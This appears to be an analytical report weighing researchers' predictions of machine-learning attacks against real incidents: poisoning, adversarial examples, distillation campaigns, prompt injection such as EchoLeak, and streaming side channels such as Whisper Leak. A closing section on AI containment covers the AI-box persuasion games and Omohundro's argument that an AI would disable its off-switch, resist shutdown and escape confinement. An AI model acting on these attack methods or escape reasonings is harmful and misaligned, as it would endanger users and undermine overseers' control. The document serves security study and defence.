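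In a neural network, the best direction for each pixel is harder to find, so the attacker computes a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's answer. Normally, only a "white-box" attacker, who can see the numbers inside the model, can do this. A "black-box" attacker, who can only submit inputs and see the answers, can estimate the right changes from many queries, or work them out on a similar model and hope they also fool the target.

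Model extraction means copying a model without its owner's consent. Using an ordinary customer account, the attacker sends the model many inputs, records the outputs, and trains a new model on the pairs. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied models hosted by the commercial services Amazon and BigML. The 2006 classification had no separate category for this kind of theft. It also left out attacks on the surrounding system, such as eavesdropping on a chatbot's encrypted traffic.

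### Poisoning with and without mathematics

The best-known hostile case of poisoning is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that kept learning from its conversations on Twitter. Without any calculation, users taught it to produce racist tweets. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) re-examined supposed real-world attacks on machine learning in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, but left Tay out because people had carried out the attack by hand.

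Leaving Tay out makes sense if the question is whether companies need mathematically hardened models. Raff and colleagues point out that Microsoft could have prevented the episode by having someone review the incoming data and each new version of the model. But the omission makes the researchers' forecasting record look worse than it was. The 2006 classification covered anyone who influences the training data, as Tay's users did. It didn't single out chatbots, so researchers probably deserve credit for foreseeing the weakness but not the attack itself.

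There is much less evidence of hostile use of calculated poisoning. Raff and colleagues looked for poisoning by attackers with limited knowledge of the target and found no examples. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) mentions an earlier survey in which practitioners reported real cases of poisoning, which is some evidence that cases go unpublished. Calculated poisoning therefore stays in the second grade, while crude poisoning gets the top grade.

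The laboratory studies also assumed that attackers had a lot of access. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered 10–30% of the training data, and in the other three, more than that. An outsider who could rewrite a fifth of a company's private data could probably use that access for a more damaging attack.

Attackers can more easily reach models that learn from public data, because they could poison the data before a company collects it. Grosse and colleagues surveyed people who build AI systems. Among those whose training data was closed to outsiders, 17% had still taken more than half of it from public sources. About half of all participants adapted models that somebody else had trained, which might already contain a backdoor.

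Large language models are trained on enormous amounts of web text, and an attacker may need to poison very little of it. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those documents made up less than a thousandth of one percent of the largest model's training text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment provides little evidence about more harmful behaviour, but it weakens the objection that poisoning requires an unrealistic share of the data.

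### Adversarial examples and cheaper tricks

Spammers were evading filters well before 2013. Some padded their messages with words that the filter associated with normal email, a "good word" attack that researchers had described by 2005. The 2013 paper therefore can't be credited with predicting evasion in general, but its claim that an attacker could calculate changes too small for a person to notice was new.

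Ten years later, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) summarised a workshop of experts from industry, government and universities. It reported that attacks on machine learning had so far happened mostly in research settings, with some evidence of real hackers exploiting deep-learning systems. It also noted that attacks are hard to define, since people who wear sunglasses may confuse a face-recognition system without meaning to.

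In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched for attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts had to check.

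Apruzzese and colleagues analysed these pages by hand and found that most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They then studied a small set of the others and published screenshots of 100 pages, which used tricks that had been known for decades.

The study covered only pages that had left the detector uncertain, so it could have missed good adversarial examples. If an attacker had calculated one, the detector might have been confident that the page was harmless, and no expert would have looked at it. In their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues conceded that they could not yet prove the claim in their title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their work for the claim that no real attacker is known to have used gradients to evade an intrusion detector. This restatement adds no new evidence, but it suggests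 that no well-known counterexample had turned up by then.

A contest held in 2021 suggests why attackers might not bother with the methods in research papers. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both teams relied only on what they already knew about phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last, so the extra queries may well have saved a good deal of human effort. Researchers usually measure how hard an attack is by counting queries, which leaves out that effort.

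Real systems are also harder to study than a single model. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block large-scale activity such as repeated test queries, and the system delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell what worked. Academic researchers mostly ignored such systems, perhaps partly because of how universities reward research. Of 1,549 papers at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 were about attacking or defending machine learning. Only three of these gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour.

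Raff and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from individual cases. They examined eight supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. Three were researchers' experiments: copying a translation model, wearing a printed pattern on a hat to defeat face recognition, and playing a sound that fools a voice check. Three more were weaknesses that outsiders found and reported. In one, researchers copied text from an antivirus program's list of trusted software into malware, and the program then judged the malware harmless.

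In the two remaining cases, somebody apparently meant to do harm or to profit at another's expense. Thieves in China used deepfakes made from stolen photographs to pass a tax office's face check, and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. In 2011 Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results for Bing by tracking what people searched for in their browsers, which Microsoft denied. Neither case involved a calculated, imperceptible change to an input.

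Hardening a model against adversarial examples usually makes it less accurate on normal inputs, so Raff and colleagues worked out when the trade is worthwhile. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by hardening. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that attacks fool the hardened model no more often than normal inputs do, and that all errors cost the same. The error rates are then

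(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p* for the ordinary model, and
1 − *A* + *z* for the hardened one.

The accuracy lost to hardening, *z*, equals the accuracy lost to attacks when *z* = *Ap*, where *A* is the model's accuracy and *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the limit drops to about 0.01 points. Training a hardened model can also take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation.

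The limit depends heavily on the assumption that all errors are equally harmful. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the limit returns to about 0.94 points even when only one input in 10,000 is an attack. Raff and colleagues therefore still recommend hardened models for some banks, government bodies and suppliers whose models many other companies use.

Calculated adversarial examples get the second grade, for attacks demonstrated in a laboratory. They provisionally count as a false alarm, with the end of 2026 as the deadline, after 13 years and an unusually large amount of research.

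### How much access attackers have

Grosse and colleagues tested the researchers' assumptions with a survey instead of waiting for attacks. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked on AI systems anonymously answered questions about what outsiders could see or change in one of their projects. The team compared the answers with the threat models of the six attacks that researchers had studied most. Two of the six target private data. An attacker using membership inference tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, and one using attribute inference tries to learn general properties of that data.

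| Attack | What the attacker needs | Share of participants whose system allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | To reach the training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | To reach the training data and submit inputs | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | To see inside the model and submit inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | To submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | To submit inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
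| Membership inference | To submit a known record and see the output | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | To see inside the model | 4.8% |

An attacker could try each attack on at least one system, but few systems were open to the attacks that require access to the training data or the inside of the model. These shares count the systems an attacker could try to attack, and nobody tested whether an attack would have worked.

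Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers tend to grant attackers too much access. Their argument is well supported for white-box attacks but weaker for queries. Of 11 papers on black-box evasion, eight described attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of participants set their limit in that range. Most allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with a higher limit or no limit. In total, about 29% of participants allowed at least 100 queries, including those who set no limit.

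The participants were mostly from Europe and North America, and about a quarter of them skipped some questions. The timing matters more, because the survey began when ChatGPT was only a few months old and the team excluded people who said they worked only with tools like it. The results therefore describe the kind of AI that companies built for themselves before chatbots became dominant, but the two attacks that soon became most prominent targeted large language models.

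### Copying models through fake accounts

Raff and colleagues called model theft "problematically unrealistic". They reasoned that an attacker could build their own model with similar effort, and that a thief would always lag behind because a stolen copy would never be better than the original. They gave the example of volunteers who had reproduced much of an expensive OpenAI language model and released it for free.

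On 23 February 2026 Anthropic announced that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had been copying the abilities of its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses. By September it was attributing to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

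The method, called distillation, trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic acknowledges that the technique is legitimate and that AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. These campaigns were hostile because they lacked permission. They used fraudulent accounts and broke Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, so its claim alone would be somewhat weak evidence. Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported the general charge in September 2026. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names six Chinese companies, including the four that Anthropic had accused, and dates the copying to at least late 2024. The Chinese companies also targeted GPT, Gemini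 and Grok. The agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' own records, and they too have an interest in the rivalry with China, so the existence of the campaigns is better established than their exact size.

Extraction gets the top grade. The 2016 paper preceded the recent campaigns by about eight years, and the attacks in both cases used the same mechanism and ordinary customer access. The main difference is that Tramèr and colleagues copied whole models, most of them fairly simple, while the recent campaigns copied valuable skills, such as reasoning, from models far too large to copy completely.

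The argument that theft is pointless failed because building a leading model became extremely expensive. A company that would otherwise be far behind benefits from being only slightly behind, and the agencies say that distillation made the Chinese companies' development much faster and cheaper. Raff and colleagues were advising the average business, though, as they made explicit in the version they published in 2025. They still kept the passage calling model theft unrealistic, although the campaigns had already begun by then, according to the agencies.

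The campaigns also show a gap in the survey's approach to queries, because a limit on queries per user does little against someone who can open thousands of accounts. Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts averages about 670 per account, which would not look unusual for a busy customer. Anthropic evidently still considers this a problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse, and the only case involving the company's most powerful types of model was one of distillation.

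### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Researchers predicted poisoning and extraction, so checking whether these attacks later occurred tests the precision of their forecasts. Prompt injection is a better test of recall, which is how many of the attacks that occurred had been predicted. It became one of the main security problems of language models, but it was not among the six most-studied attacks that Grosse and colleagues asked about in 2023.

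A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so an assistant summarising an email may follow a sentence in it that looks like an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model writes the hostile instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts it in a web page, email or document that somebody else's assistant may read. This attacker doesn't need to see inside the model, alter its training data or have an account.

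Security researchers had understood for decades that the damage depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. In 1988 Norm Hardy described an incident at the computer company Tymshare. A compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

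Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy" because it had its own permissions but also acted for the user, and it could not distinguish which authority it was using when it wrote to a file. He proposed that users pass a permission along with the file name, so that the compiler could write only where the user was allowed to. An assistant that can read its owner's private files and also reads email from strangers is in much the same position.

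The comparison covers only part of prompt injection. A language model can treat an email as a command, which Hardy's compiler never did with a file name. Web developers also faced a version of this problem in SQL injection, which dates from the late 1990s. In that attack, a database runs part of what a visitor typed into a form as a command. Programmers can largely prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, but language models have no equally reliable way to keep the two apart.

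Hardy's paper gives only half of the mechanism of prompt injection, and the target did not exist yet, so it doesn't count as a prediction by the standard used for the 1995 paper on Intel processors. It would still have been useful, because a developer who took it seriously would have limited what an assistant can do after reading a stranger's text, even if no one had yet shown how to fool the model. The Graz group's KAISER patch was valuable in the same way, because it blocked an attack the group hadn't had in mind.

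Machine-learning theory has a weaker claim to having predicted real attacks. Prompt injection fits the 2006 classification, as an attack on a finished model that causes a particular mistake, but the classification is broad enough to fit almost any attack. Later research mostly used what *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* describes as the standard threat model, which counts a network as robust if it still labels a certain percentage of altered test inputs correctly. That model suits prompt injection poorly, because an email containing an instruction has no correct label and the attacker has no reason to keep the change small. In 2020, the same paper already doubted that the standard model fitted real deployments, and found that attackers had other methods besides adversarial examples.

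The first warnings about prompt injection came from people using the models. The AI security company Preamble reported the problem privately to OpenAI in May 2022. That September, the engineer Riley Goodside demonstrated it publicly and the programmer Simon Willison named it. Within days, pranksters on Twitter had taken control of an automated account that used a language model to reply to posts about remote work. Defenders who relied on public warnings therefore had almost no time to prepare for direct prompt injection.

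Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in February 2023 and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chatbot. A serious case in a business product followed more than two years later, in June 2025, when the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could leak internal data, even if the employee never clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected, so EchoLeak is a proof of concept.

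Some researchers had meanwhile begun to use indirect injection for their own benefit. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 scientific papers from 14 institutions, apparently meant to get favourable reviews from reviewers who relied on chatbots. It isn't clear whether any of the instructions worked, but failed attempts count under CISA's test. So indirect injection gets the top grade, with a lead time of a little over two years.

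Overall, the large literature on machine-learning security before 2022 did not predict prompt injection. If the relevant research also includes a few months of experiments by programmers and small companies, the attack was predicted, though direct injection was predicted only just in time to count.

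## Side channels in deployed language models

Prompt injection surprised most researchers, but chatbots also have a weakness that researchers had studied for years in other systems. Encryption hides the content of a message, but usually not its length or when it was sent. Researchers showed in 2001 that an eavesdropper could use this information to help guess a password, and in 2024 that an eavesdropper could use it to work out what a chatbot was telling someone.

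### Keystrokes and web pages

Administrators use SSH to control a distant computer over an encrypted connection. SSH sends each keystroke in its own packet as soon as the user presses the key, so an eavesdropper can measure the gaps between keystrokes. In *Timing Analysis of Keystrokes and Timing Attacks on SSH*, Song, Wagner and Tian (2001) found that the gaps depend on which keys are pressed. Two letters typed with different hands took less than 150 milliseconds, while a letter and a number typed with the same hand took the longest.

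The time gap between two keystrokes revealed about one bit of information on average, across 142 pairs of characters. That is very little, but an eight-character password has seven gaps. An eavesdropper can also tell when someone is typing a password, because the remote computer echoes ordinary typing back to the screen but not passwords.

Song and colleagues wrote a program that ranked possible passwords by how well they fitted the timings. In five of ten tests, the right password was in roughly the top 1% of the list. Someone guessing blindly has to try half the list on average, so the timings made the search about 50 times faster, which would cut a 65-day search on one PC to 1.3 days. That estimate uses the median position, though. The mean position was 2.7%, which makes the search only about 19 times faster, and ten passwords are too few to show which figure is more typical.

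Random delays are a poor defence because an eavesdropper can average them out over many logins, as Kocher found with timing attacks on cryptographic keys. Song and colleagues preferred to send a packet every 50 milliseconds whether or not the user had typed anything, which used 1,280 bytes per second. The CERT Coordination Center's *Weaknesses in the SSH protocol simplify brute-force attacks against passwords* (2001) stated that CERT knew of no practical solution, but also that the attack only speeds up guessing and had worked only on touch typists with regular habits.

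Song and colleagues warned that the problem affected any protocol that encrypts interactive traffic. *Side-Channel Leaks in Web Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2010) showed that it affected websites too. When a search box suggests words, the server sends a new reply after every letter, whose size depends on the letters typed so far, so an eavesdropper can work out the letters one at a time. A four-letter word takes at most 4 × 26 = 104 comparisons, instead of the 26⁴ = 456,976 needed to try every combination.

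Other sites leaked more sensitive information. A tax site showed extra questions only to people who qualified for a deduction, so the pattern of traffic revealed their approximate income. In a conference talk on the same work, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2010) described an investment site that drew each customer's holdings as a pie chart. An eavesdropper could use the size of the image file on the first day to narrow about 80,000 possible charts to about 800, then use the sizes from the next few days and public fund prices to narrow those to one.

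The obvious defence is padding, adding meaningless data to disguise the sizes. Padding increased traffic by about a third where it worked, but it didn't work on the tax site, where the number of steps also differed between users. Chen and colleagues concluded that the problem seemed to be industry-wide.

### Why streaming leaks a chatbot's answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Many chatbots send each token as soon as it is ready so that users can start reading immediately. As in an SSH session, small pieces of text then travel one per packet. Packet sizes reveal even more than timing, because the usual encryption makes each packet as long as its contents plus a fixed amount.

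In an example from Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* (2024), a user asked about Portugal, and the first two packets of the answer were 95 and 93 bytes long. Subtracting a fixed 91 bytes leaves 4 and 2, the lengths of "Port" and "ug".

Many different sentences can have the same sequence of token lengths. For example, "She has a ___ and a ___" has nearly 800,000 completions with a four-letter noun and a five-letter one. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, therefore trained a language model to translate sequences of token lengths into English. They trained it on answers from GPT-4, whose stock phrases made the task easier.

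In the headline result, the attack accurately reconstructed 27% of opening segments, roughly the first sentence of each response, and inferred the topic of 53%. For whole responses, the figures were 9% and 38%. On captured traffic from OpenAI and Microsoft services, the attack inferred the topic of between 18% and 53% of openings.

The standard for getting the topic right was also fairly generous. For example, a guess about alcohol harming sleep patterns counted as a success when the real sentence was about alcohol harming liver function. Cloudflare reproduced the supplied examples but found that accuracy varied greatly with other answers and models. It added that an eavesdropper can't check whether a guess is right.

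Timing also leaks information. To respond faster, many providers use speculative decoding, in which the system drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them. The answer arrives sooner when the drafted tokens are correct, which happens more often for predictable text. Speculative decoding resembles the speculative execution behind Spectre, and it leaks information for a similar reason. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, who used timing differences to identify the topic of conversations on open-source systems with over 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could only distinguish between specific messages or infer the user's language.

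### Whisper Leak

Some providers hid token lengths after Weiss and colleagues reported the problem, and others already sent tokens in groups. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could still recognise a topic without knowing the exact lengths.

The two Microsoft researchers chose one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded only the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted packets. Collecting the data took about a week per model. The researchers then trained classifiers on 80 of the versions and tested them on the other 20, so that a classifier could not succeed just by recognising a question it had seen before.

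Their main measure is the classifier's precision averaged over all levels of recall. Precision here is the share of flagged conversations that are about money laundering, and recall is the share of money-laundering conversations that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%.

McDonald and Bar Or write that the attack scored above 98% on 17 of the 28 models, but their results table shows only 12 above 98%, though 17 were above 97%. Sending tokens in groups did not reliably weaken the attack. Alibaba's models sent about four tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 99% on them. Amazon's models sent only one or two at a time, yet the attack's scores on them were among the lowest, from 71% to 78%. Nobody has established why.

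### False accusations at one in 10,000

Nearly half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering. On a real network almost none would be, so even a classifier that made few mistakes in the laboratory could flag far more unrelated conversations than relevant ones. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. For 17 models, they projected that the classifier would find 20% of the conversations on the topic with no false positives. Microsoft concluded that a government agency or internet provider could reliably identify people asking about a chosen subject, but cautioned that the figures were projections from limited data.

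The caution matters more than the conclusion. The published percentages fit a test on about 2,300 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the total, so "100% precision" means that the classifier wrongly flagged none of those 2,300. Suppose it had flagged one, and somebody then used it on a million unrelated conversations and 100 about money laundering. It would wrongly flag about 430 people. If it also caught half of the real targets, its precision would be

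50 / (50 + 430) ≈ 10%.

Nearly the same thing happened to four of the 17 models when the projection raised recall from 20% to 50%. Five others did worse, and eight stayed at 100%.

Even if a test finds no errors in 2,300 trials, the true error rate could be as high as 3 / 2,300, or about 0.13%, by a standard rule of thumb. At that rate, the classifier would raise 1,300 false alarms per million conversations. With a recall of 20%, it would catch 20 real targets, so it would wrongly flag about 65 people for each one it correctly flagged. The experiment can't distinguish this outcome from one with almost no false accusations.

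The classifier is also most likely to make mistakes on neighbouring subjects such as tax fraud, which probably came up rarely in the random Quora questions. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Whisper Leak* (2025), Bar Or recalled informally asking about money and about laundry machines without triggering the classifier. Even a correct flag reveals only the topic, and many of the test questions asked whether money laundering is illegal, which a law student might ask.

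An eavesdropper with more data could probably do better than these results suggest. McDonald and Bar Or collected about 121,000 recordings from one model, and the classifiers were still improving as the data grew. Longer conversations, which they did not test, may also leak more than single questions.

### Caches shared between customers

Response times can also leak information, even to an attacker with no access to anyone's network traffic. Many prompts begin with the same text, so some providers cache the work a model has done on one prompt and reuse it when another starts the same way, which makes the second answer begin sooner. If customers share this cache, a fast reply can reveal to one customer that another recently sent similar text. Researchers demonstrated this attack on language-model services in 2024. It works on the same principle as spying through a processor's cache.

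Providers can keep each customer's cache separate, but they then lose the savings from sharing. They can also delay fast answers to match slow ones, but this sacrifices much of the speed. *Mirage* (2026) proposes delaying only traffic that looks like systematic probing. The delays must be fairly long, because in its tests, disguises that added less delay still left differences an attacker could exploit.

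### What the defences cost

Weiss and colleagues contacted the affected companies around the start of February 2024. Most had patched their systems within a month, but four, including Anthropic, did not respond to six weeks of messages. Cloudflare added a string of random length to each piece of the answer, a fix that required no changes by its customers.

The repairs were evidently incomplete. In 2025, McDonald and Bar Or found that OpenAI's models still sent single tokens to software developers without such padding. After their report, OpenAI and xAI added protections in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Several other providers declined to act or never replied.

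McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences on GPT-4o-mini, a model that was unusually hard to protect:

| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Grouping tokens worked much better on most of the other models tested. The seemingly small drops in the table may matter a great deal when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, a model with a score of 93.4% had a projected precision of only 1.5% at 20% recall. Microsoft's claim that its padding removed the practical risk is therefore plausible for mass surveillance.

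That argument is less convincing when an attacker already suspects a small group. If one in ten of the group's conversations is about the topic, a classifier with the same error rates would be right about 94% of the time. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) studied a related leak that reveals which model someone is using. Rewording the prompts cut the attack's accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, so this leak was also reduced but not eliminated.

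### An old warning and no known victims

The 2001 paper was about people typing rather than machines replying, so it doesn't count as a prediction of these attacks. The 2010 work came closer because it covered the sizes of replies from online services. Together they made the leak foreseeable to anyone designing a service that sends encrypted text in small pieces. Yet in early 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's 2022 launch, Weiss and colleagues found that none of the vulnerable services padded its messages.

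Designers probably wanted fast, lively answers and never thought of streaming as a security decision. Bar Or said on the podcast that many programmers can't conceive of such leaks. Google's Gemini models were among the less exposed, with scores of 82% to 84%, apparently because they sent text in larger chunks. McDonald and Bar Or think providers who grouped tokens probably did so for convenience.

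These side channels get the third grade because they forced a defence, although it took little effort. Weiss and colleagues had a working attack when they published, so the lead time to a demonstration was zero. No hostile use appears to have been publicly documented as of early December 2026. Cloudflare said in March 2024 that it had seen none, but this is weak evidence because providers can't detect a passive eavesdropper.

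Padding can't explain the lack of known attacks before 2024, when the streams were unprotected, or on the services that never added it. There would probably have been few attacks even without padding. An eavesdropper needs access to the network and a separate classifier for each model, and would learn only a topic or an unreliable guess at the text. There are also easier ways to learn what users discuss with chatbots. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 chatbot sites and found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies and nine sent users' exact prompts.

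The exception is a government that already monitors its country's internet traffic but cannot compel a foreign chatbot company to hand over records. Such a government could find the attack worth the effort. Random padding has so little overhead that providers were right to add it without waiting for someone to be harmed. It doesn't protect older conversations, because anyone who recorded the unpadded streams can still analyse them.

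## Theories of AI containment, 2002 to 2021

People started most of the attacks on chatbots and other models described so far. From 2002, a few writers considered a different danger, that an AI system might itself try to get past the limits its developers had set. They were mostly concerned with superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field. No such system existed to experiment on, so they relied on role-playing games, philosophical arguments and mathematics.

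### The AI-box conversations

One common proposal was to keep a superintelligent AI in a "box", a sealed computer that could only exchange text with its developers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thought this would fail because the AI could persuade someone to release it. When people replied that they would refuse, he offered to play the AI and try to persuade them.

Yudkowsky ran this test twice in 2002, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. Yudkowsky played the AI, and the players talked in a private text chat for at least two hours. He promised to pay the other player, the gatekeeper, $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for not letting him out. Both gatekeepers reportedly let him out. In three later games for higher stakes, he reportedly won once and lost twice.

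Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote down the full rules of his AI-box experiment after the second game. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up but may resist in any way, including by ignoring good arguments or dropping out of character. The person playing the AI can't offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricks don't count. The game therefore tests only persuasion, whereas a real AI might also deceive the gatekeeper or find someone more careless to talk to.

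The players may reveal nothing except the outcome. Yudkowsky's reason was that sceptics who read a transcript would say the argument wouldn't have convinced them. But the secrecy also means that nobody can judge whether the argument used on the 2002 gatekeepers, who had at most $20 to lose, would work on a person guarding a real and dangerous machine.

Other people later played the game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one win in each role. Another player described giving in, in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. People probably write about surprising games more often than dull ones, so these reports can't show how often gatekeepers lose.

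Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. They show that some confident people will change their minds within a few hours when little is at stake. They are much weaker evidence about trained staff, and no evidence about whether an AI would want to leave. The claim that a superintelligence could persuade a gatekeeper to release it is also hard to refute, like the security warnings that Herley criticised, because holding out against a human player does not show that a superintelligence would fail.

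### Why a chess robot might resist shutdown

The AI-box games took the AI's wish to escape for granted. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, tried to explain where such a wish could come from. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. The paper came out in conference proceedings in 2008. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his talk at that conference, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

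1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however the system works inside.
2. Better software or hardware helps with almost any goal, and the benefit lasts. The system will therefore try to improve itself, but carefully, because a mistake could change its goals.
3. Improving itself includes removing inconsistencies. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could spend all its money travelling in circles. According to a theorem from economics, an agent can rule out losses of this kind only by acting as if it were maximising the expected value of some score, called its utility function.
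4. The system will protect its utility function, because a future version with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones.
5. It will protect itself. A chess robot that someone has switched off wins no more games.
6. It will acquire resources such as energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, and it has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

Omohundro concluded that even a chess robot would resist shutdown, break into other machines and copy itself unless its designers were very careful. He didn't expect software barriers to help much, since a capable system would look for ways around them.

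To illustrate the fifth step, suppose a robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on, but there is a 1% chance that its owner will switch it off before it plays any of them. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 990 wins. If disabling the switch is certain to work but takes the time in which the robot would have won five games, it can expect 995. It therefore disables the switch, although nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

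Whether Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off depends on whether it has information about the switch, can reach it, has goals beyond the current game, and loses points for interfering. His argument therefore depends more on the robot's design than he suggested. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by the university research group Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that a chess program can't act outside its search space. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which search only chess moves. The objection is weaker for a system that can run commands on a computer, because some of its possible actions affect its own confinement.

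The most useful criticism, Armstrong's *AI prediction case study 5*, separates two versions of the claim. It accepts the weak version, that an AI could develop these drives, since each step makes the system better at its original goal. The strong version, that an AI very probably would, needs further assumptions. The economic theorem shows that an inconsistent agent can lose money, but not that it will lose much or rebuild itself to prevent such losses. People are inconsistent, yet they mostly avoid being cheated repeatedly. An agent might also decide that rewriting its goals as a utility function is too risky, because it could permanently lose something it values.

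People pose another problem for the strong version, because many intelligent people don't seek more power or try to become more rational. As *AI prediction case study 5* points out, the argument works only if AIs would have different motives from these people, or if the same people would develop the drives once they became superintelligent. Commenters on the post replied that someone who gives up a little rationality for pleasure is still pursuing what they want. That is fair, but it doesn't rescue the prediction, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, including that of a robot that helpfully switches itself off. To predict anything dangerous, the argument also needs the assumptions that the goals will be fairly simple and that pursuing them will harm others.

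In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) also examined human motives as a possible weakness in the framework, along with objections from physics and moral philosophy. None of this makes the drives unlikely, but a prediction about "sufficiently powerful" systems is as hard to refute as one about a "sufficiently motivated attacker". A fair test needs a system that can plan, has a goal that confinement obstructs, and has some means of acting against the confinement.

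### Bostrom and the leaky box

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom divided possible safeguards into those that limit what an AI can do and those that shape what it wants. His chapter on the first kind, which the think tank IEET has summarized, covers two forms of boxing. Physical containment restricts the equipment an AI can use to act on the world, and informational containment restricts what it can learn and communicate.

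Informational containment depends on people, because somebody has to read the AI's answers. Bostrom thought a clever enough AI could trick that person into releasing it. Limiting it to yes-or-no answers might make this harder, but he still doubted that the AI would stay contained.

As an example of a physical failure, Bostrom suggested that an AI without robot arms or a network connection might still send radio signals through the electrical activity of its circuits. A metal enclosure would block them, but he argued that many people would not have thought to build one until somebody mentioned the problem. He took this as a reason to expect other weaknesses that nobody had noticed yet.

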